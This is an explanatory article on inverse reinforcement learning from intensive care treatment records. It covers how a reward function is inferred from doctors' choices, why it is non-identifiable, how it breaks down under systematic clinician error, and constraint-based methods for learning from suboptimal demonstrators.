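# Clinicians' treatment choices as a reference for good decisions: suboptimal demonstrations and trajectory pruning in learned reward models

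## How a reward function is learned from treatment records

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a decision-maker values from a record of what they did. Researchers have applied it to taxi drivers and helicopter pilots and, since about 2013, to doctors, whose decisions hospitals record alongside patients' vital signs. Its use with doctors raises the question of whether a program that learns its goals from their decisions learns good medicine.

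A reward function learned from treatment records is a numerical summary of how the doctors in those records practised, and it is only as good as the assumption made about how well they practised. Most clinical studies in the field assume that the doctors chose almost optimally. The way the reward function is inferred determines how much the result depends on that assumption.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is named for reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a person writes down the goal as a reward (a number for each situation) and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, the researcher already has the behaviour and looks for the reward.

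### States, treatments and values in intensive care

Both problems use the same model, the Markov decision process. A state summarizes the patient's condition at one moment, using measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and urine output. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) sorted measurements from intensive care patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) into 200 clusters of similar readings and used each cluster as a state. The actions are the available treatments. That study had four: no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening blood vessels), a bolus of epinephrine, or both together.

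A transition probability is the chance that a patient in a given state, after a given treatment, moves to a particular next state. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often that move occurs in the records. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that these estimates converge on the true probabilities if every pair of state and action keeps occurring. Some pairs are rare in hospital records, because doctors seldom give a vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure is fine. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, note that accurate transition models are rarely available in clinical settings. A Markov model also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in the patient's history that matters.

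A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one patient's states and treatments. A trajectory used as an example to learn from is called a demonstration. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The reward function assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number for how desirable it is.

Doctors rarely choose for the next half hour alone, so the model also needs a measure of what an action leads to. This is the action value, written Q(s, a): the reward expected from giving treatment a in state s, including everything that follows. If V(s′) stands for the value of being in the next state s′, then

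Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, T the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### One patient, one decision

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and the doctor can treat or wait. Treating restores normal pressure with probability 0.8, and waiting does so with probability 0.4. Normal pressure is worth 1, low pressure is worth 0, and the episode ends after one step. The action value of treating is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and that of waiting is 0.4.

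A perfect maximiser would treat every such patient. Real records never look like that, and a model in which doctors always take the best action would give zero probability to any chart in which one of them waited. The usual repair is the soft policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/temperature):

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

with the sum over all available actions b. Better actions are more likely, and worse ones still happen. At a temperature τ of 0.3, the difference in action value of 0.4 becomes 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, and exp(1.33) is about 3.8. The odds of treating are 3.8 to 1, so a doctor who follows this policy treats about 79% of the time.

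The temperature sets how strongly choices depend on values. Cao and colleagues point out that raising it makes the choice probabilities more equal, while lowering it towards zero makes the clinician choose the highest-valued option almost every time. In the example, the probability of treatment is 60% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.1. The temperature has no natural value. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep it fixed at 0.3 throughout, including for intensive care data, because changing it rescales the quantities they want to compare.

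For longer trajectories, the formula stays the same, but Q also includes expected future rewards. The value of a state becomes V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), a smoothed maximum of the action values in that state. The equations for Q and V must hold simultaneously in every state.

The remaining 21% of decisions can be interpreted in two ways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as random mistakes. Economists, who have used the same formula for decades, assume instead that the decision-maker always picks the best option, given values that depend partly on private considerations the analyst can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two interpretations produce identical data when their scale settings match. So if a chart shows that the doctor waited, the wait could have been a mistake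 or a good decision made for an unrecorded reason, and the soft policy fits either way.

### Running the example backwards

If the reward is hidden, the analyst has only the records, which show treatment in 79% of cases, and the transition probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Under the soft policy, the difference between the two actions' log probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, equals the difference between their values. Kang traces this step to econometrics, where it is called Hotz–Miller inversion. The odds of treatment are 3.8 to 1, and their logarithm is about 1.33. Multiplying by the temperature of 0.3 gives 0.4, so treating is worth 0.4 more than waiting. Treating also raises the chance of normal pressure by 0.4, so normal pressure must be worth 1 more than low pressure.

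This calculation also shows why one might learn a reward instead of copying the doctors. A program that copies them treats 79% of patients, and 72% of all patients end up with normal pressure. A program that maximises the learned reward treats everyone, and 80% end up with normal pressure. The learned reward can therefore lead to better decisions than the ones it was learned from, but only if the 21% of decisions not to treat were scattered departures from a sound preference. If the doctors shared a bad habit, the inversion would turn that into a reward too.

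Real problems don't allow the inversion state by state. With 200 states and a few thousand patients, many combinations of state and treatment are too rare for a stable percentage. Researchers therefore describe states by a modest number of features and learn one weight for each. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is the standard way of doing so. They built it for GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over 100,000 miles of driving, and they worried from the start that such behaviour is noisy and imperfect. (They also threw out roughly 30% of the trips beforehand as too short, too cyclic or too noisy.)

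The learned policy must reproduce the average feature values in the demonstrations and otherwise be as random as possible. In the blood-pressure example, the only feature is whether the patient ends with normal pressure, and its observed average is 72%. The analyst starts with a guess for its weight in the reward, say 0. The soft policy then treats half of patients and predicts 60% recovery, which is too low, so the analyst raises the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the policy treats 66% of patients and predicts 66% recovery, which is still too low. At 1.5 it predicts 75%, which is too high. At 1 the prediction matches the records, and the search stops. In general, the analyst adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the observed and predicted averages of its feature. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this method is equivalent to choosing the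 weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

With two actions and one feature, matching the average determines the policy. The requirement that the policy be as random as possible starts to matter when there are more options. Suppose the ward stocks two drugs, each of which restores pressure with probability 0.8. A recovery rate of 72% still implies that doctors treat 79% of patients, but any split between the two drugs fits. The maximum-entropy solution divides them evenly, at about 40% each, because the chosen feature does not distinguish between them. If the doctors strongly preferred one drug, the learned reward would not reflect that until someone added a feature for it.

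If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the demonstrators' average feature values earns exactly as much true reward as they did, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee is reassuring when the demonstrators are taxi drivers, but in medicine it means only that the policy is as good as the doctors in the records.

How the method handles chance matters in hospitals, where outcomes are uncertain. The 2008 method uses an approximation that exponentiates the reward of each possible outcome and then averages, so an unlikely good outcome gets a lot of weight. Gleave and Toyer explain that this can produce risk-seeking behaviour. In the example, it lowers the probability of choosing treatment to 66%, because it gives more weight to waiting, which is less likely to turn out well. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, averages before exponentiating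 and yields the soft policy above, in which the probability of treatment is 79%.

### Many rewards, one set of records

In the backward calculation, normal pressure came out worth 1 more than low pressure. This result assumes that doctors care only about the resulting pressure and that the temperature is 0.3. Without both assumptions, other answers fit the charts equally well. If the temperature were 0.6, a gap of 2 would produce the same 79%. If doctors may also like or dislike the treatment itself, quite different goals fit the same charts. The table gives four of these goals, all at a temperature of 0.3, with the treatment rate each predicts for the usual drug and for a weaker one that restores pressure only half the time.

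| What the doctor values | Treats with the usual drug (0.8) | Treats with a weaker drug (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure 1, low pressure 0 | 79% | 58% |
| Normal pressure 2, low pressure 1 | 79% | 58% |
| Normal pressure 2, low pressure 0, treating costs 0.4 | 79% | 34% |
| Pressure worth nothing, treating itself worth 0.4 | 79% | 79% |

The first two rows differ by a constant, which never changes a decision. The third describes a doctor who cares more about recovery but worries about side effects, and the fourth describes one who prescribes purely out of habit. Data on the usual drug cannot distinguish these doctors, however much we collect, although they would make different choices as soon as the pharmacy changed supplier.

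Ziebart and colleagues already called the problem "ill-posed", since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The soft policy rules out that extreme case, because under a zero reward doctors would choose at random. It leaves a large family standing, which Cao and colleagues describe exactly. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

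reproduces the observed policy, and every reward that does so has this form. The simplest member sets v to zero everywhere, which leaves τ log π(a | s): an action is good in proportion to the logarithm of how often doctors choose it. That is custom written out as a standard of care, and on the evidence of the records it is as valid as any other member of the family.

With 200 states and four treatments, a full reward table has 800 entries. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, 600 in all, so 200 numbers remain free, and data from more patients would not determine them. Recent theory refines this result, but the ambiguity remains. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same family of rewards and selects one by a least-squares rule. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous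 states and adds that the reward is also free wherever the demonstrators never go, which in a hospital includes every treatment that no doctor in the data tried on a given kind of patient.

Extra assumptions can narrow the family. Bovenzi and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which excludes the last two rows of the table but assumes that a drug's harms always show up in the measurements. Economists often set the reward of one "anchor" action to zero in every state. Kang calls this a normalisation, and it is harmless for predicting behaviour under unchanged conditions. It would be an odd description of clinical goals, though, because with "no treatment" as the anchor, leaving a patient in shock untreated gets the same reward as leaving a healthy patient untreated. Cao and colleagues rely on data instead. Observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different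 environments makes the reward identifiable up to a constant. The weaker drug in the table provides the second environment. In practice, this would require two hospitals with different conditions and doctors who want the same things, and it is hard to check that the doctors do.

### What clinical researchers wanted from it

Learning a reward from treatment records is still worth trying, mainly because doctors find it hard to write one by hand. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) stresses that a program that learns treatment policies from old records depends heavily on the reward it starts with, because it cannot safely experiment on patients. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give an example of what a doctor might leave out. An intensivist asked why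 they give a vasopressor may say that it is to raise the blood pressure, without mentioning that they also keep the dose low to avoid shock caused by the drug itself. A program that had only the stated goal might overdose the patient.

Chadi and Mousannif's survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, traces the earliest clinical attempt to Asoh and colleagues. In 2013, Asoh's group inferred doctors' rewards from diabetes records and considered the results preliminary. The survey's definition of the problem describes the expert's policy as "assumedly optimal". Two later intensive care studies apply that assumption.

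Yu and colleagues studied when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give them until then. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Their reward had seven components, developed with guidance from clinicians in Pennsylvania, including stable vital signs and time spent on the ventilator. They then used IRL to learn the weights. They modeled the doctor's choices with a Boltzmann distribution over action values, which is another name for the soft policy. The largest learned weights were on the penalty for each extra hour of ventilation (0.28) and on keeping vital signs in range (0.26), and they concluded that doctors give these priority.

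The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A policy with the learned weights agreed with the doctors' combined decision on ventilation and sedation in 53.9% of test cases. A policy that weighted all seven components equally agreed in 53.5%. Here is non-uniqueness in real data: two very different accounts of what doctors care about, and 0.4 percentage points between them. (The records do exclude something, since three randomly drawn sets of weights managed only 14% to 24%.)

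Yu and colleagues learned the reward from what they call "presumably optimal treatment trajectories". They left out patients whose hospital stay ended badly and those ventilated for under 24 hours, but did not otherwise select for good decisions before training. For testing, they labelled cases as non-expert if an attempt at unassisted breathing failed or the patient needed intubating more than once, which they attributed to wrong decisions. Although the reward was meant to capture experts' goals, the learned policy matched doctors' sedative doses more often in cases with repeated intubation (63.4%) than in expert cases (44.5%). Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to recover, but dosing may also be more uniform in patients who are ventilated repeatedly.

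The hypotension study by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez followed in 2020, with 16,502 patients from the same database and 25 possible combinations of vasopressor and fluid dose. The researchers wanted a reward that a doctor could read. Their model sorted five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high, and gave each of the 243 possible combinations a reward, with a penalty that pushed most rewards towards zero. This readable version matched 64% of doctors' actions. A less constrained version matched 71%, and the plain imitation model the researchers started from, which has no reward, matched almost 74%.

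A practising intensivist then reviewed the learned rewards. High rewards for good blood pressure and urine output made sense to him, but some of the intermediate rewards did not. In places the model penalised creatinine levels more than blood pressure, although neither vasopressors nor fluids have much effect on creatinine. The extreme rewards were similar across runs, but the order of the intermediate ones changed, which is consistent with the study's statement that rewards are "inherently non-identifiable". Such a review is a useful check that the reward describes what intensivists aim for, but it cannot establish that their treatment choices served those aims well, because the method assumes they did. The study defines IRL as starting from trajectories of a policy "which we are told is (near) optimal".

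The assumption persisted after both studies. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study from 2026, still includes it in its description of clinical IRL. Benac and colleagues explicitly adopt it as a prior belief in clinicians' expertise, and ask what would have to be missing from the records for that belief to hold. Bovenzi and colleagues instead assume that some of the recorded decisions were poor, and remove the worst-scoring trajectories before learning the reward a second time.

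## What reward learning infers when the demonstrators make mistakes

In the blood-pressure example, doctors treated 79% of patients, and the learned value of normal pressure was 1. The untreated 21% did not distort this estimate, because the soft policy predicts exactly that share. The soft policy is the behavioural model here, the assumption about how people's actions follow from what they value. The estimate becomes distorted when doctors make more mistakes than the model predicts, or mistakes of a different kind.

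Suppose the doctors want normal pressure as much as before but treat only 60% of patients. An analyst who doesn't know that their preference is unchanged repeats the calculation. The odds of treatment are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and their logarithm is 0.405. Multiplying by the temperature of 0.3 gives a difference in action value of 0.12. Treating raises the chance of normal pressure by 0.4, so the analyst infers that normal pressure is worth 0.12/0.4 = 0.30.

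Suppose the doctors treat only 30%. The odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and because this is below 1, its logarithm is negative, −0.847. Multiplying by 0.3 and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.64, so the analyst concludes that the doctors prefer low pressure.

The table adds what happens to patients, first under the doctors and then under a program that maximises the learned reward.

| Doctors treat | Inferred value of normal pressure | Recover under the doctors | Recover under the program |
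|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.00 | 72% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.30 | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | no preference |
| 30% | −0.64 | 52% | 40% |

In the second row, the program does much better than the doctors it learned from. In the last row, it does worse than they do because it always makes their most common choice.

### Random slips and shared habits

Random slips can explain the 60% treatment rate. If doctors decided two cases in three by coin toss and the rest as before, they would treat about 60% of patients. Coin tosses pull the rate towards 50% but never past it, so they can shrink the inferred value of treatment but cannot reverse its sign.

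The treatment rate can fall to 30% only if something pushes many decisions the same way. Suppose that in 62% of cases, doctors hold off on treatment because the ward has a custom of waiting for a second low reading. If they treat 79% of the remaining patients, they treat 30% overall. This is a systematic error, a mistake that many demonstrators make in the same direction. The doctors still value normal pressure at 1, but the analyst still infers −0.64.

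More records make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate, −0.64, without correcting it. The 95% margin of error is about 0.10 with 1,000 decisions and about 0.01 with 100,000.

The shrinkage from 1 to 0.30 doesn't change what the program does when normal pressure is the only goal, since it treats everyone in both cases, but it can when there is a second goal. Suppose the analyst has correctly learned, from other and more careful decisions, that the doctors subtract 0.2 for the drug's side effects. With normal pressure worth 1, treating gains 0.4 and loses 0.2, so the program treats. With normal pressure worth 0.30, treating gains only 0.12, which is less than the 0.2 lost, so the program does not treat and the patient's pressure stays low. Random slips do little damage if they are equally common in every kind of decision, but if doctors slip more in one kind than in another, the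 learned trade-off between their goals is wrong.

The learned reward doesn't always reproduce systematic errors. Suppose the waiting custom applies only to older patients, who make up half the ward, so that doctors treat 30% of them and 79% of the rest. A reward that ignores age has to fit the combined rate of 55%, which gives normal pressure a value of 0.14. That value is far too low, but because it is positive, the program would treat both older and younger patients. If the analyst adds age as a feature, the model fits the charts better, but the learned reward then favors low pressure in older patients. A richer reward describes what doctors do more faithfully, including their bad habits.

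### How much error the method tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong behavioural model still yields the right reward. They classed the learned reward as either right or wrong, counting it as right if, for instance, it ranked all policies in the same order as the true reward. This test did not distinguish slight errors from disastrous ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the learned reward can be from the true one.

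They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The analyst assumes the doctors follow a model f, but they actually follow g. If the true reward is R₂, the analyst sees the policy g(R₂) and looks for a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). The model f is ε-robust to g if every such R₁ lies within ε of R₂. (The full definition also requires that the inferred reward lie within ε of the true one when the doctors do follow f, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f and g differ.) In the example, f is the soft policy and g is the soft policy with the waiting custom added. Since f(−0.64) = g(1), f can be ε-robust to g only if the rewards −0.64 and 1 are within ε of each other.

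Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect how policies rank. Subtracting one reward table from the other would be a poor measure, because doubling every reward changes the table a lot without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are almost equal but lead to opposite decisions. Reward can also shift between time steps, or between the possible outcomes of one treatment, without changing the ranking. The method takes the smallest version of each reward that such shifts can produce and scales it to length 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite order, and close to 0.5 when they have little to do with each other. A small distance also limits how much one can lose by optimising the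 wrong reward.

By this measure, the random slips did no damage in the simple example, because the distance between values of 1 and 0.30 is 0. The waiting custom did the most damage possible, because the distance between 1 and −0.64 is 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct behavioural model guarantees a nearly correct reward only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, so the soft policy, which is continuous, lacks it. However small the permitted change in the policy, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to stay within any ε below 1, the maximum.

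The blood-pressure example shows why. If normal pressure is worth 0.01, doctors following the soft policy treat 50.3% of patients, and if it is worth −0.01, they treat 49.7%. The goals are opposite, but the treatment rates differ by less than one percentage point. The theorem still applies if the analyst rules out such small rewards as unrealistic. For example, if normal pressure is worth 10.01 and low pressure 10.00, swapping the two values barely changes the doctors' behaviour but reverses the ranking of policies.

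This is a worst-case result, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. If doctors treat 79% of patients, that share would have to fall by 29 percentage points to reverse the inference. The theorem is most worrying for patient states where doctors are split nearly evenly, and a model with 200 states may well contain some.

Another theorem concerns the discount factor, which the analyst has to assume. If the assumed value differs even slightly from the doctors' own, the guarantee fails for every ε below 0.5, so the learned reward may be practically unrelated to the true one. This holds for both optimal behaviour and the soft policy.

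Skalse and Abate explain the reason with three states, which could be intensive care, a step-down unit and the ordinary ward. A patient can go from intensive care to the ward directly or through the step-down unit. Any reward can be turned into a second one by adding 99 for entering the step-down unit and subtracting 100 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 99 and cancels the gain, so both rewards predict the same choices and an analyst who assumes 0.99 cannot tell them apart. At 0.95, the loss counts as only 95, so the second reward favours the step-down unit by an extra 4, which may be enough to change where the patient goes. Larger additions and subtractions can make this difference arbitrarily large.

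The same failure occurs if the analyst's transition probabilities are at all wrong, as estimates from hospital records always are. Only the temperature parameter can safely be wrong, because an error in it only rescales the reward.

Rewards that give 99 at one door and −100 at the next are contrived, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards might avoid some of the negative results. The analyst would then have to be sure of not excluding the true reward. They also limit the problem to cases where IRL is used to learn someone's goals. If the aim is only to imitate a person, a false account of their goals does no harm as long as the imitation is good. The error does matter when the learned reward is supposed to define good care.

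Experimental results agree with the theorems, though they are less stark. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that tested many models of human irrationality. A wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even without a guarantee.

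### Why the charts cannot reveal the mistakes

A program could try to infer both what the doctors want and how they go wrong from the same charts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward together explain the records if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy. Some planner does this for any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the observed policy.

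Three accounts fit every chart from the ward where doctors treat 30% of patients. The doctors may want normal pressure but follow a custom that holds them back, they may want low pressure and pursue it with the usual amount of noise, or they may have no preference and act out of routine. In the previous section, data from a second hospital could narrow down the reward only because we assumed the soft policy. Once the planner is also unknown, watching the doctors in more settings may not help, since an account with a suitably chosen planner can match what they do in each one. Whatever policy a program adopts, some reward that fits the records makes its loss at least half of the worst loss possible.

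Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any such program contains the observed policy implicitly, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. A few extra lines then convert the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "these people have no goals and simply act like this". Another is "whatever they do is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and they take the best immediate reward". So the degenerate explanations are always among the shortest. (The second is close kin to the reward from the previous section that scored each treatment by how often doctors chose it.)

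We cannot even tell whether a goal is good or bad by choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the correct account of the doctors and replace the planner with one that minimises its reward, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. An account in which doctors skilfully seek normal pressure is therefore about as simple as one in which they want low pressure but consistently act against that goal.

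Program length depends on the programming language, so the results assume a language in which such small operations take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that any sensible account of human error is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. They support this with examples but label it a conjecture, and the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

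The paper's solution is to add what it calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that do not come from the observed behaviour. People constantly rely on such assumptions when they judge each other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, and an observer can tell which one Alice has only by knowing how she reached her decision, and even then must assume something about what her thoughts refer to.

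One easy assumption is that doctors do not want their patients' blood pressure to stay low. This rules out the value of −0.64 but does not recover the value of 1. If the analyst requires the value of normal pressure to be zero or more, the best fit to a treatment rate of 30% is exactly zero, as if the doctors did not care whether pressure returned to normal. To recover the 1, the analyst needs a specific account of the error, for example that custom leaves 62% of patients untreated regardless of what the doctors want. The 30% who are treated are then 79% of the remaining patients, which again gives a value of 1. But the analyst would have to get the 62% from a source other than the treatment rate.

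### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

The analyst may only need to assume a limit on how much the demonstrators' mistakes reduce the reward, which is a weaker assumption than a description of how each demonstrator goes wrong.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studied this idea for a group with one perfect expert and several imperfect ones. If the perfect doctor always treats low pressure, the analyst can infer only that normal pressure has some positive value. If a second doctor always waits, and the analyst knows that this doctor does at most 0.1 worse in expected reward, the value also has an upper limit. Waiting gives up 0.4 times the value of normal pressure, so that value can be at most 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The perfect doctor's choices alone would not have limited how much the mistake could matter.

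Poiani and colleagues show that imperfect experts help narrow down the reward most when they behave quite differently from the perfect expert and yet do nearly as well. An expert who copies the perfect one adds no information, and neither does one whose shortfall is bounded so loosely that any reward satisfies the bound. The analyst also needs enough records from each imperfect expert, and more if that expert's choices are erratic. In a hospital, a greater obstacle is that someone has to identify a doctor whose decisions are perfect.

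Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed that requirement. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a number ε_k, the most by which that person's expected reward can fall short of the best achievable. A candidate reward survives if no demonstrator falls short by more than their declared amount when that reward is the judge. In symbols, there must be numbers v(s) such that

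v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a, and

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The first line makes v(s) an upper bound on the discounted reward anyone could obtain from state s onwards. In the second line, μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and d_k(s, a) is the share of time that demonstrator k spends in state s giving treatment a, with later moments counting for less. This line lets the bound exceed the demonstrator's reward by at most ε_k, and the factor 1 − γ puts both on the same scale. The constraints are linear in r and v, so standard software can handle them, and they need no temperature or other model of how people choose. Each demonstrator's constraints rule out some reward functions, and the analyst keeps those that satisfy everyone's constraints.

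In a group of ten doctors with equal numbers of patients, one treats 90% of low-pressure patients, and the other nine follow the waiting custom and treat 30%. Their pooled treatment rate is 36%, and fitting the soft policy to it gives a value of −0.43 for normal pressure. The constraints can instead be applied to each doctor separately, with the value of normal pressure allowed to be anything from −1 to 1. If the true value is 1, the good doctor loses 0.4 on one patient in ten, a shortfall of 0.04, and the others each have a shortfall of 0.28. In this example, the analyst declares exactly these bounds. If the value were −1, the best policy would be never to treat, and the good doctor's shortfall would be 0.36, well above the declared 0.04. The good doctor's constraint rules out every value below −0.11. The other nine doctors' constraints rule out no values, and their number makes no difference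 because their records are never pooled with the good doctor's.

The analyst still has to choose a value from the remaining range, −0.11 to 1. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, and they suggest random choice as the baseline if no natural one exists. That advice would backfire on this ward. Random choice treats 50% of patients and the average doctor treats 36%, so the rule would pick −0.11. With "never treat" as the baseline, it would pick 1. The choice of baseline is another normative assumption, and it matters most when the typical demonstrator does worse than chance.

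### When the bounds recover the right goals

Kim and colleagues prove two recovery theorems. Both assume that the declared bounds do not rule out the true reward, and both measure success by how far the truly best policy can fall short of optimal under any reward that satisfies the constraints. If that shortfall is zero, the policy is optimal under every such reward.

One theorem applies when the demonstrators, individually or as a mixture, come close to the best policy. It limits the shortfall to the distance between their behaviour and the best policy's, plus their declared bound. The good doctor treats 90% of patients and leaves 10% untreated, while the best policy treats everyone. They differ by 0.1 in the share treated and 0.1 in the share untreated, so the distance is 0.2. Adding the declared bound of 0.04 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.24. The actual worst-case shortfall, at a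 value of −0.11, is about 0.04.

The other theorem does not require anyone to be close to the best. It applies when, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator exposes it. Compare the wrong reward with a right one, meaning a reward under which the true best policy is optimal. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is the sum of three things:

- the best policy's own shortfall under the wrong reward
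- the change in the best policy's lead over the demonstrator in going from the right reward to the wrong one
- the demonstrator's shortfall under the right reward

A wrong reward is ruled out if the best policy's shortfall exceeds some tolerance δ, its lead grows, and the demonstrator was already within δ of the declared bound, because the total then exceeds that bound. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough to rule out all wrong rewards this way. In principle, then, a group of doctors who are each good with one kind of patient and poor with the rest could together reveal the right goals.

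This theorem requires an upper bound within δ of the demonstrator's true shortfall, so a safe but looser bound is not enough. It also requires a problem with enough different decisions. It can never apply to the single blood-pressure decision, because any reward that favours waiting reduces the lead that "always treat" has over each doctor.

Methods that fit all demonstrations at once can fail even in easy cases. Kim and colleagues construct one with a single decision between two actions, where one demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and a crowd of others always takes the wrong one. The maximum-entropy method may assume a different temperature for each declared level of quality, as long as the temperatures are fixed in advance. With a large enough crowd, it still learns a strong preference for the wrong action. Improving the good demonstrator makes the guarantee from the constraints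 arbitrarily tight but does not remove this error, because the crowd can always be larger. Methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations fail in a similar case. Two mediocre demonstrators and an excellent one are each ranked above a bad one, but the excellent one is never compared with the mediocre ones, and the method gives all the reward to the mediocre choice.

Kim and colleagues simulated the crowd's error in a maze, a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. The simulated demonstrators ignored any portal they did not know. The researchers set every bound to 0.1 and measured how far the true best route fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

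| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are closest to the hospital problem. For each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators make the same mistake. The maximum entropy method learns almost nothing from the extra demonstrators, but the constraints remove nearly all of the error.

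In another test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that require five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers checked how often the learned model scored the correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. With the constraint method, this happened 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than the 50% from giving every answer the same score. These are good results, but the simulated demonstrators had clearly defined gaps in their knowledge. Doctors' mistakes are less regular, and analysts of clinical data aren't given the best treatment choices to compare against.

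### Who could set the bounds for doctors

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest tuning them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually while checking how well the result performs on held-out data. That check is easy in the maze, but in a hospital it requires an independent measure of good care, and the analyst turned to IRL because no such measure was available.

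Guessing how far the doctors fall short is risky, because a bound set too low excludes the correct reward. If the analyst assumes that the nine doctors who treat 30% fall short by at most 0.15, when the true figure is 0.28, the resulting constraint rules out every value of normal pressure above 0.54, including the correct value of 1, but still allows every negative value. A bound set too high only leaves more rewards to choose from.

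Clinical trials could supply some bounds. Suppose a trial shows that a drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 80%. If recovery is the goal, a doctor who gives the drug to only 30% of similar patients loses 28 recoveries per 100 patients compared with treating them all. But the trial already supports treating them all, so that decision doesn't require a learned reward. The bound would be useful only if it helped identify goals that also govern decisions without trials.

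Hospitals could also compare doctors' results. If one group is known to outperform another by some margin, Kim and colleagues' method can use that as another linear constraint. These comparisons show which group is better but don't measure how far the best group is from the best possible care. They can also mislead if some doctors see sicker patients or act on information missing from the chart.

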